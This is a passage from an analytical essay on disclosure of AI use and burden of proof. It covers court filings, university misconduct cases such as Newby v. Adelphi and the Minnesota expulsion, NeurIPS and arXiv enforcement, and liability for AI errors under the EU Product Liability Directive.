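In most experiments, readers think less of work once they learn that AI helped produce it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025), 261 people judged authors before and after learning how much AI had contributed. Ratings of trustworthiness, competence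 and likability generally fell. The drop was largest for personal messages and smaller among readers who knew more about AI.

Disclosure can instead raise expert readers' trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning researchers rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when a label stated how much a language model had contributed. Without a label, they focused on looking for signs of AI, such as the word "delve". Many of these participants already favoured disclosure, so judges or clients may not react the same way.

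The effect of disclosure also depends on how AI was used. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers the same papers with different statements about AI use. Disclosing help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating, while naming an AI as the author significantly lowered every reviewer's rating. Stating that an AI agent had done research work had an effect between these two, and the harshest reviewer took off 0.48 points when asked only for a rating. Disclosing ordinary assistance may therefore have almost no effect on ratings, at least where software does the reviewing.

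Disclosure seems to hurt students more. Some academics in a study covered by Times Higher Education's *Academics 'marking students down' when they suspect AI use* lowered marks for AI use, then changed their minds when told that the guidelines allowed it if declared. A study by Matthew Vetter and colleagues found that students who disclose AI use face accusations more often than those who hide it, according to a summary by the University of Economics – Varna. Students who disclose may also use AI more heavily, which could explain part of the difference. Disclosure can also disadvantage some people more than others. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who declares AI translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and they suggest hiding such statements from reviewers.

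Writers who hide their use of AI can still be penalised, because readers guess. Isley and colleagues compared applicants with similar records and essays of similar quality, and estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 2.6 percentage points. Admissions officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, whether or not they were right. If writers expect this, the inequality should count only the extra loss from confirming what readers already suspect. That loss may be small for a clumsy AI essay, but a skilful user who raises no suspicion still faces the full penalty for disclosing.

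Writers may be least willing to disclose AI use when readers most want them to. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that when a writer let AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less necessary.

### What an unchecked declaration still does

A declaration can make concealing AI use a separate wrong. In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas* (Northern District of Texas, 2025), a lawyer used ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions and put 11 nonexistent quotations into his client's sworn statement. After the opposing lawyers noticed, he filed a notice admitting the AI use and listing the errors. His earlier filing had no disclosure on its first page, so Judge Ed Kinkeade found that he had falsely certified that he used no AI. The judge ordered him to pay the other side's costs of replying to the filing and take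 two hours of courses on AI.

The false certificate seems to have added little to the punishment, because Kinkeade based the sanctions on the invented quotations, which broke the ordinary rule that factual claims need evidence. The certificate would have mattered more if the quotations had been real, since the lawyer would then have broken only the disclosure rule, but the opposing lawyers would have had no reason to look for a violation.

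If silence counts as certifying that no AI was used, an honest lawyer can also make a false certification without knowing it, because a junior secretly used a chatbot. In the Eastern District of Texas, if the court has "good reason to suspect" undisclosed AI use and the party does not reasonably dispel the concern, the judge may impose sanctions, including dismissal of the case. That comes close to shifting the burden of proof to the party, so a person who kept no drafts could lose a case even if nobody used AI.

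Declarations may also prompt people to check their work. Judges told reporters that their orders teach lawyers and self-represented litigants about the risks of AI, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. This is plausible for people who have never heard of hallucinated citations, but it is only the judges' impression. Scholars quoted in the same article worry that the orders discourage lawyers from using AI and add another obstacle for people without lawyers.

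An honest declaration can show a reader where to look for errors. One federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires filers to identify exactly which portions contain AI-generated content, so an opponent can check those pages first. Conference policies that list which uses to disclose are less helpful for finding false references. ICLR recommends but does not require disclosing AI help with finding literature or formatting references, which are probably the uses most likely to produce false ones. Respondents to Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey also thought those uses rarely needed disclosure.

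Readers can infer very little from a missing AI declaration. Suppose AI contributed to 500 of 1,000 papers and authors declared it in 150 of those 500. Of the 850 papers without a declaration, AI contributed to 350, or 41%. An editor who checked references only in the declared papers would skip those 350, so it makes more sense to check the references in every paper.

A declaration can also protect its author. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that if a detector later flags the paper, the declaration can serve as evidence of how much AI the author used, because it was made before any dispute. This evidence is weak, since a dishonest author could have written the same thing, but it is better than an explanation given only after the accusation.

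### Duties that cover almost everyone

A blanket duty to disclose AI use becomes less informative as that use spreads. If 95% of authors use AI for something, a statement that they used it raises a reader's estimate only from 95% to 100%. Readers learn more from what the authors used it for, which is why Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend separate rules for each task. ICLR's template for authors closely follows the one they propose. Tasks are still a rough guide, because the survey's respondents wanted disclosure more when the author supervised the AI loosely, and a list of tasks does not show how close the supervision was. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy. Many of them borrow rules from four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a statement should contain.

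When AI is built into everyday tools, honest people can't be sure whether they have anything to disclose. The Northern District of Texas defines generative AI as a tool that can generate new content in response to a prompt "such as a query". Read literally, that covers the many search engines that now put an AI-written summary above their results, so a lawyer who read one while looking for a case would certify falsely by staying silent. In Georgia, the phrase "in any capacity" could cover a spelling checker. If lawyers followed such rules to the letter, they would disclose in every filing, and judges would soon stop reading the disclosures.

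The Civil Justice Council's narrower test is also uncertain. It excludes administrative uses such as spelling, transcription and formatting, and depends on whether AI influenced the substance. After the Council's final report, lawyers complained that even routine preparation and research might count as "influencing" a witness's evidence, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. If a solicitor uses AI to summarise the documents and bases questions to the witness on that summary, the witness may not know that AI shaped the questions and could sign the declaration in good faith.

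### Certifying accuracy instead

A signer can certify that every cited case exists and supports the point without knowing who or what found it. This avoids the problem of embedded tools and carries no stigma. Anyone can check the certificate by looking up the cases, so a false one is much easier to expose than hidden AI use. A certificate that covers a bad citation is false even if a junior typed the citation by hand.

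Many existing certificates lack this advantage because they apply only to AI output. The signer of Denton County's certificate confirms that a person verified whatever generative AI created or contributed to. Someone who wrongly believes that no AI was involved can sign it sincerely without opening any of the cited cases. The certificate would cover this situation if it applied to every citation, as the one the Ninth Circuit imposed on the firm in *LNU* does.

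The incentive to check can still be weak. If 5% of unchecked briefs contained an invented case and opponents noticed 60% of those, a fine of $3,000, about the median in the American decisions Vaquill counted, would cost the lawyer an average of $90 per unchecked brief. That is less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Suspension, embarrassment and lost clients probably deter lawyers more than the fine does. People can also start pasting in a certificate without reading it, like the statement in the 95 ICLR papers.

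American lawyers already make much the same promise when they sign a brief. eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024) recommends an article in which Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown argued that existing rules are enough to hold people accountable for their filings, with or without AI. This seems right for lawyers, for whom a separate certificate is at most a useful reminder. It could do more for people without lawyers, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Under guidance for judges in England, if such a litigant's document looks like a chatbot wrote it, the judge may ask what checks the person made and should explain that they are responsible for what they submit to the court.

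## Who must prove AI use in misconduct cases

When a university bans AI from an exam, any misconduct charge under that ban is about AI use itself. A certificate that every citation is real does not help the university, because a chatbot's answer can be entirely accurate. Formally, the university usually bears the burden of proof, but in practice some procedures have shifted it to the student. In 2026 the organisers of one conference track openly shifted it to authors.

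### How sure a panel should be

A panel should find against a student only if the probability that the student broke the AI rule exceeds *W* / (*W* + *C*), where *W* is again the harm of a wrongful finding and *C* is the harm of a missed one.

Both costs depend on the penalty. *C* is easy to misjudge because it measures the good the penalty would have done if the student was guilty, such as correcting a false mark or deterring others. A workshop does an honest student little harm, but it also achieves little with a dishonest one, so the threshold for requiring one is not necessarily low. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units. The last column shows how many times more often the evidence must occur among students who used AI than among those who did not, if 10% of students used it.

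| Penalty | *W* | *C* | Threshold | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 1 | 1 | 50% | 9 times |
| Failed course | 20 | 5 | 80% | 36 times |
| Expulsion | 190 | 10 | 95% | 171 times |

If a detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, an AI essay is 80 times as likely to be flagged as a human one. A flag from that detector would justify a failed course but not an expulsion. If the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of human essays, an AI essay is 800 times as likely to be flagged, and a flag would justify any of the three penalties, provided that AI-generated wording alone proves a breach. It often does not, because many universities allow some help from AI.

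### Newby v. Adelphi

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay that a tutor from his support programme had helped him with. His professor gave it zero and reported him for using AI because Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI. The professor wrote in the report that Newby said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and recommended that he take a three-hour course on academic integrity. Newby sent the university's academic integrity officer written objections and the results of two other detectors his parents had tried, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

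The officer told Newby in reply that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the right to register for courses. This surprised the professor, who had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision rather than rely on his judgment. He emailed Newby that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed to the same officer, who refused the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

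In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber of the Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a trial court, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In such cases, New York judges decide only whether a private university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation and left the finding "devoid of reason". Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser of his choice, which its code promised. The code required a preponderance of the evidence, but the officer had not considered the two contrary results. Newby also had no real appeal, because his appeal went to the person who had made the original decision.

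Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin was reliable or whether Newby had used AI. She faulted the officer for ignoring the two other detectors, but their results were fairly weak evidence. If a detector misses half of all AI essays, a clean result only halves the odds of AI use. Her reading of the email seems generous to Newby, since the professor criticised the procedure but never wrote that the accusation was wrong, though he suggested that Newby repeat his denial. Her procedural grounds are much stronger. A university with the same 100% score could probably defend the same finding if it had weighed Newby's evidence and sent his appeal to someone else.

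The family spent six figures on legal costs to overturn an order to attend a workshop. According to Newsday, they felt they had no choice because the same thing could have happened again and led to expulsion. *W* should include that risk. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per essay, a student who submits forty essays has about a 4% chance of being falsely flagged. If each flag led to a finding, and a second finding to expulsion, *W* for the workshop would rise from 1 to 8.6 (1 + 0.04 × 190) and the threshold from 50% to 90%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would be about 98%. A university that wants to assign workshops on weak evidence should therefore not count them against the student later.

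### An expulsion on "more likely than not"

Five days after the Newby judgment, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a far heavier penalty, expulsion. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) describes the case of Haishan Yang, who was in the third year of a health economics doctorate at the University of Minnesota. In August 2024 he sat an exam that allowed class materials but banned AI. The four graders became suspicious, and one who put the questions to an AI program saw similarities between its answers and Yang's. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and both sides cross-examined witnesses.

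The panel unanimously found that the student had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in his work, his repeated excuses and his inconsistent testimony. It did not rely on detector evidence.

By the formula, a panel that expels a student at just over 50% treats a wrongful expulsion as no worse than leaving a cheat in the programme. Few people would accept that. The panel may have been much surer, but its finding does not show how sure it was. The graders' judgment alone is not strong evidence, since the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study ranked essays correctly only about 70% of the time. Specialists marking their own exam should do better because they know the class material, but two competent answers to the same question will often look alike, whoever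 wrote them. Yang's inconsistent testimony is more persuasive, though a frightened innocent student can also contradict himself.

The appeal judges concluded that substantial evidence supported the finding and that the university had followed its procedures. LCW's *Federal court upholds university's disciplinary process in AI misconduct case* reports that a federal judge had already dismissed a separate suit by Yang in October 2025, partly because detailed notice, an advocate and a full chance to present evidence satisfied due process. The Newby and Yang cases therefore differ mainly in the hearing each student received. Neither ruling gives much guidance on how certain a university must be.

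### What a British ombudsman asks for

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an ombudsman for higher education. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden on the university to prove what the student did, "not on the student to disprove it". The university must prove it on the balance of probability, and a panel must explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. The OIA published summaries of six complaints alongside this guidance on 15 July, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

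In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, software flagged an autistic student's essay. The student sent the panel planning notes and pointed out that the same software had wrongly flagged an earlier essay. The panel compared the new essay with the student's other work, some of which it never showed the student, and gave a mark of zero. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the panel had not properly considered the notes or given sufficient reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

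In another case, a postgraduate's essay cited references that did not exist. The student blamed slips in recording a large number of sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university treated the fake references as a strong indication of AI use and failed the student on the module. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why the student's evidence was unpersuasive, and the university agreed to reconsider the case. It could start by applying the Ninth Circuit's test from *LNU v. Blanche* and comparing each false reference with the real source the student named. If the title, authors and journal are all different, a recording slip cannot explain the error, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

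The OIA found one complaint not justified where the student had told examiners that AI helped write a dissertation but had not disclosed this on the submission form, which asked about AI. An admission is the easiest way to meet the burden of proof, so panels have a reason to find one where none was made. In another case, a student who was not a native English speaker said in a viva, an oral examination about the submitted work, that they looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the OIA found no such admission in the transcript.

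### Prima facie proof in Germany

German courts also put the burden of proof on the university, but they let it rely on prima facie proof (*Anscheinsbeweis*). In *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (2023), the Administrative Court of Munich required that the facts fit a typical pattern from which general experience justifies the conclusion, and that nothing in the particular case make an unusual explanation seriously possible. The burden of proof does not shift to the student, but to defeat the prima facie proof, the student must show that another explanation is seriously possible, not just name one.

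The applicant in that case wanted a place on a master's programme at the Technical University of Munich. Software marked 45% of his essay as very likely AI-written, and two academics with experience of such essays then read it. It stood out from other graduates' essays and from the one he had submitted a year earlier, and it had features typical of AI text. The university also had ChatGPT write an essay on the topic, and the result was similar. The applicant objected that he was really being penalised for writing too well, and that the unmarked passages were just as fluent as the marked ones. The university answered that the software leaves some AI text unmarked to keep its error rate down.

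The court refused to order the applicant's provisional admission because he would probably lose the main case. It did not need to decide how reliable the software was, since the university had used the result only as a reason to look more closely. In *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024), the same court accepted that software and an independent check by experienced academics can together provide prima facie proof.

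The earlier essay is evidence against the claim that this applicant simply wrote exceptionally well, but a person who has failed once has good reason to work harder or hire an editor. Hiring an editor would not have helped his case, because applicants had to declare that they had written the essay without outside help. The court concluded only that he had received unauthorised help, and the university did not have to show whether a person or a machine had provided it. A rule against outside help from any source is easier to enforce than a rule against AI alone.

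In February 2026, the Administrative Court of Kassel held that a single undeclared use of generative AI is enough to make a piece of work no longer independent, according to a blog post by the company Acurio. OECD's *German Court Upholds Student Exclusion for Unauthorized AI Use in Exams* (2026) reports that the court upheld the exclusion of two University of Kassel students from resits, which ended both their degrees. Hochschule Stralsund (2026), a university of applied sciences, now warns its students that undeclared AI use counts as serious deception.

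If one undeclared use can end a degree, an honest student has little protection besides the standard of proof. Legal slides in Universität Potsdam's *KI und Prüfungen* (2026) summarise that standard as requiring that no other explanation be possible. This is stricter than the Munich court's wording and better suited to such a severe penalty.

### Authors who had to prove their innocence

For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report an experiment, NeurIPS required authors to write the text substantially themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes, and state how they had used it. The track's chairs then ran the AI detector Pangram on 969 submissions (NeurIPS, 2026). They split each paper into windows of about 100 words and scored it by the share of windows that Pangram flagged. Pangram's usual windows are about three times as long,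 and it can flag a long window when AI wrote only part of it. Using shorter windows cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with one above this score | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The author denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
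| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The 178 rejections could not normally be appealed. The other 123 papers would also be rejected unless their authors sent evidence by 15 June. The chairs wanted an online version history with one checkpoint before any AI editing and another just after the heaviest AI editing. Authors also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that a person had checked the result.

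The chairs openly defended this as a choice about the burden of proof. Outsiders often can't distinguish authors who use AI heavily but responsibly from authors who break the rule. Telling them apart takes time, and the chairs thought it wrong to make the research community do that work. Authors who use AI extensively should keep records and show them on request.

This is a good argument, but a limited one. Only the authors can know how they wrote the paper, and saving versions takes very little effort. A rejected author can also submit elsewhere, so a mistake does much less harm than an expulsion. But the policy that authors agreed to required only a statement about AI use, not a version history. The chairs expect such an audit trail to become the default in future years, and the demand will be fairer once authors know about it before they start writing. It is also hard to apply to authors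 who used no AI, since they have no versions from before and after AI edits to show, although the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

The argument also depends on how often Pangram flags papers that follow the rule. As a control, the chairs ran it with its usual windows on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, held before ChatGPT's release. None scored 50% or higher. With a sample of 159, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, which would be 18 papers if people had written all 969 submissions. The real rate is probably far lower, because larger tests found that Pangram almost never flags human writing.

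It is harder to distinguish permitted copy-editing from forbidden drafting. The chairs tested this by taking one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and having GPT-5.5 treat them in a dozen ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. But if it misread the copy-edited prose of a quarter of all authors, a test of ten would still produce no false flags about 6% of the time. Requiring flags on most of a paper's windows protects an author against scattered errors, but gives little protection if something in the author's style triggers the error every time. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of real abstracts, and Pangram flagged most of them. Their model may have edited more heavily than the chairs would allow, but an author can't measure where that limit falls.

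The rule about denials is the most doubtful part. At a score of 60%, an author who had declared some AI use faced no penalty, while one who had denied it lost the paper. This has some logic, because a denial rules out the innocent explanation that permitted editing caused the score. Suppose 100 authors have scores between 50% and 80%, of whom 60 had AI draft the text, 35 used it for permitted editing and 5 did not use it. If 40 drafters, 5 editors and all 5 non-users deny using AI or declare nothing, the rule rejects their 50 papers. Of those papers, 80% broke the drafting rule, compared with 60% of the whole group.

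So a denial makes a breach more likely in this example. But the rule also catches every author who truthfully denied using AI, and gives them fewer rights than an author with a score of 85% who admitted to some editing and could send a version history. Only 22 papers fell under this rule, and Pangram's record suggests that few if any of their authors were innocent. Allowing them to appeal would have taken the chairs very little work. The ICML organisers had a stronger case for rejecting papers without review, because they could calculate the chance that a hidden phrase had appeared by accident.

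### arXiv's "incontrovertible evidence"

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Under arXiv's code of conduct every author is responsible for a paper's whole contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (Dietterich, quoted in FlowingData, 2026). The ban, however, does depend on AI use, because it requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". After the year, a banned author's papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv accepts them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in a number of cases and typically ends after three such papers.

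arXiv therefore has to establish that a language model produced the material and that the authors did not check it. Some evidence proves both at once. One of Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, is a note left in a paper telling the author to replace illustrative data with real numbers from the experiment. His other example, a hallucinated reference, proves only the second point well. An author who had looked up the work would have found that it does not exist, but may have copied the reference from another paper's bibliography rather than from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that only about 57% of the arXiv references they could not match in August 2025 were AI errors. A wholly invented title and set of authors would raise that, but hardly to the point where nobody could dispute it.

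Even showing that a reference is invented can be difficult. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the references were genuine. The other 13 remained unclear, for example because a paper cited regional journals in other languages or had errors that a person could plausibly have made. Banning researchers over all 100 papers would have wrongly punished the researchers behind the 22.

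According to the same article, Brett Duane, who co-wrote the dental paper containing the distorted citation of Cabanac's preprint, said that a language model had suggested the citation and that it slipped in during drafting. The journal published a correction. On arXiv, the same explanation would have established AI use, which is the hardest part of a case to prove. An arXiv author therefore has a reason to say they made the mistake by hand, whereas American judges have given lighter penalties to lawyers who admit using AI.

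Researchers disagree about whether the ban is too harsh. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), the economist Jim Miller compares citing a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher, replies that citing works nobody has read deserves at least a year's ban. Whether the ban can be enforced may matter more than how severe it is. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, points out that thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain hallucinated references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals.

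arXiv could avoid the dispute about origin by penalising any reference to a nonexistent work, as the ACL 2026 organisers did. It would then need a lighter penalty than a year's ban, because some of the people it caught would have made an ordinary mistake.

Compared with the threshold formula, the standards in these cases are out of order:

| Decision-maker | Standard for a finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
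| Adelphi University | Preponderance of the evidence | Workshop |
| University of Minnesota | More likely than not | Expulsion |
| Universities in Munich and Kassel | Prima facie proof | Refused admission, or exclusion from resits |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Detector score, in some cases with a chance to answer it | Rejection of the paper |
| arXiv | "Incontrovertible evidence" | One-year ban |

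Minnesota could expel a doctoral student on the same standard of proof that Adelphi's code sets for requiring a workshop, while the strictest standard applies to a temporary ban on authors. A university that wants to keep the ordinary civil standard can instead reduce *W* by teaching students rather than punishing them for a minor or first offence, which the OIA already considers good practice.

### Drafts, version histories and vivas

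Process evidence, such as notes, drafts or a version history, shows how someone made the work. It can help an honest student a great deal, but asking for it can harm an honest student who has none. Suppose 70% of honest students can produce convincing drafts, compared with 15% of those who used AI. If the student whom a detector has flagged with a 90% chance of AI use produces them, that chance falls to about 66%, which is too low to justify a failed course in the earlier example. If the student has none, it rises to about 96%, which is enough for expulsion.

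That second result depends on how many honest students keep drafts. If only half do, a student without them has a 94% chance of having used AI, just under the threshold for expulsion. Students who write in one sitting, or save over the same file, won't have earlier drafts. So a university should tell students to keep drafts before it treats missing ones as evidence. Drafts don't prove innocence either, since a student can retype a chatbot's answer or ask it for a rough version first.

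A viva tests whether a student understands the work, which is different from whether the student wrote it. In one OIA case, a university decided after a viva that an international student had not shown a good understanding of their coursework, and gave it a mark of zero. The student said a long time had passed since submission. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had relied on the viva alone and never asked how the student had worked on the assignment. A student who used AI may also do well in a viva after studying the essay the night before, so vivas are better at exposing students who never read what they handed in.

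A teacher can also compare disputed work with something the student wrote under supervision. In a case described by Justiz Hamburg (2025), a pupil submitted a reading log on an English book and sat a class test on the same book eleven days later. The teacher noticed clear differences in spelling, syntax and grammar. This is good evidence that the pupil had help with the log, but the help could have come from a dictionary, a spelling checker or a parent. The differences prove a breach only if the school banned those kinds of help too.

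All these checks take time and confidence, and some students have less of both. The autistic student in the OIA case, who also had anxiety and depression and had recently lost someone close, could not attend the panel. Students working in a second language have to defend their prose in that language, in front of people who may mistake a clumsy answer for an evasive one. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) uses the misread answer about Google synonyms to argue that AI cases treat international students unfairly, and cites research showing that detectors are less reliable for non-native writers. Isley and colleagues' more recent tests found no such gap in Pangram and GPTZero. But in the Google synonyms case, the panel's misreading of the viva would have been unfair even if the detector had worked perfectly.

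Many institutions seem to have stopped trusting AI detectors. Ansari (2026), in *From policing provenance to designing for evidence*, reviewed 55 policy documents, mostly from universities and weighted towards Britain. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them, and 21 of the 55 mentioned oral or process checks. Ansari argues that universities should ask what an assessment is meant to establish about the student, instead of whether a person produced the work. If the aim is to learn what a student can do unaided, the university can test that under supervision, and nobody has to prove where an essay came from.

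Supervised exams do not suit work that takes weeks, such as a dissertation. A university could instead make a viva part of the mark for everyone. A student who could not explain the dissertation would lose marks for that, without any finding about AI use or cheating. This would take far more staff time than using a detector, and it would still disadvantage students who speak poorly under pressure.

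## Who must prove AI's part in a claim for damages

A university that cannot prove a student used AI usually has to let the mark stand. When an error has injured someone, doubt about whether AI made it can leave the victim with no compensation. The maker of a defective machine is liable under product law, while an employer is liable for its staff's carelessness, so a victim who cannot tell whether a machine or a person made the error may not know which claim to bring.

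Suppose a clinic gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the error costs her €100,000 in lost earnings and care. The nurse may have followed a wrong recommendation from the clinic's AI dosing software, or misread the prescription without opening the software. The clinic kept no log.

### Where the claim stops

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that a negligence claim in American law generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damage. In a product claim, a defect replaces the breach. Not knowing where the dose came from affects some parts of the patient's case much more than others.

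| Link | What the patient has to show | Effect of an undetermined origin |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The dose was ten times too high | None, because her records show it |
| Source | The software recommended the dose, or a person chose it | She cannot show either |
| Defect or fault | The software was unsafe, or somebody was careless | She does not know which to prove |
| Causation | The defect or the carelessness led to her injury | She can show that the dose hurt her, but not what led to the dose |
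| Loss | She lost €100,000 | None |

If a careless nurse made the error, the clinic has to pay as the employer, and the patient doesn't need to identify the nurse. Software is not an employee, so that rule does not cover its mistakes. Mukherjee and Chang call the result an "enterprise responsibility gap". A firm profits from what its AI does, but may escape liability because nobody can show whether the harm came from the training data, the firm's settings or the system's later adaptation.

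The gap seems narrower than they suggest. A clinic can be careless itself, for example by buying untested software or letting staff give unchecked doses. A firm may also owe the customer a duty that covers its machines. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

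### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. It lists software as a product, settling a dispute among lawyers under the old rules. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. An AI system already on sale by then stays under the old rules, although a major update may count as a new product.

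A directive binds governments, so each country has to pass its own law. By late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had prepared drafts, and the other twelve had published none. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but judges have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

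Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Lost income counts if it follows from one of these, as it does for the patient, but purely financial loss does not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. A lawyer fined for a chatbot's false citation has no claim under the directive either, even with a perfect log.

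It is also unclear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive also excludes information from the definition of a product. A company could argue that its chatbot's medical advice is information too. Software designed to calculate doses should probably count as defective when it gives a wrong one, but the courts will have to decide the question for general chatbots.

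### Presumptions that need a product

A person who makes a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The directive then adds three sets of presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
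- The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the patient sues the maker of the dosing software and the maker refuses to hand over its test results, the court presumes that the software was defective. An overdose is typical of a defect in dosing software, so the court also presumes that the defect caused her injury. The maker then has to address the unanswered question of whether the nurse or the software chose the dose.

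The result may still vary by country. Suppose the judge, after hearing the evidence, sees a 40% chance that the dose came from the software. In Ireland, where civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, the 60% chance that the nurse acted alone would probably be enough to rebut the presumption. German civil courts ordinarily require close to practical certainty, so if they apply that standard to the rebuttal, the maker would have to pay in full.

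For the same reason, having to show only that something is "likely" is a real concession to claimants in Germany, but it is close to what claimants in Ireland already had to prove. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith, and it is uncertain whether the directive allows that. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft makes distributors liable unless they prove that they were not careless.

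None of this helps a patient who cannot identify a product. Suppose the clinic has no dosing software, and the nurse either worked out the dose alone or asked some chatbot on a private phone. The patient would have no manufacturer to sue, no defendant whom the court could order to disclose anything, and no defect to presume. But a patient who knows the product and not its maker can ask the distributor to name either an EU-based company responsible for it or the distributor's own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it names neither within a month.

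Even when the product is known, the defendant may not have the evidence that matters. The disclosure duty applies to the parties to the lawsuit, so it covers the software's maker but usually not the clinic, which knows what appeared on the nurse's screen but is only a user. Januschewsky argues that a firm does not become a manufacturer by using AI internally, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. That seems right when the firm uses someone else's tool, but the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a clinic that built its own dosing software could be liable as its maker.

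### A withdrawn proposal and a barred excuse

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It could have covered financial losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Suppose a bank had broken its legal duty to have a person oversee the AI that screens loan applications. If this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's decision, the court would have presumed that it did.

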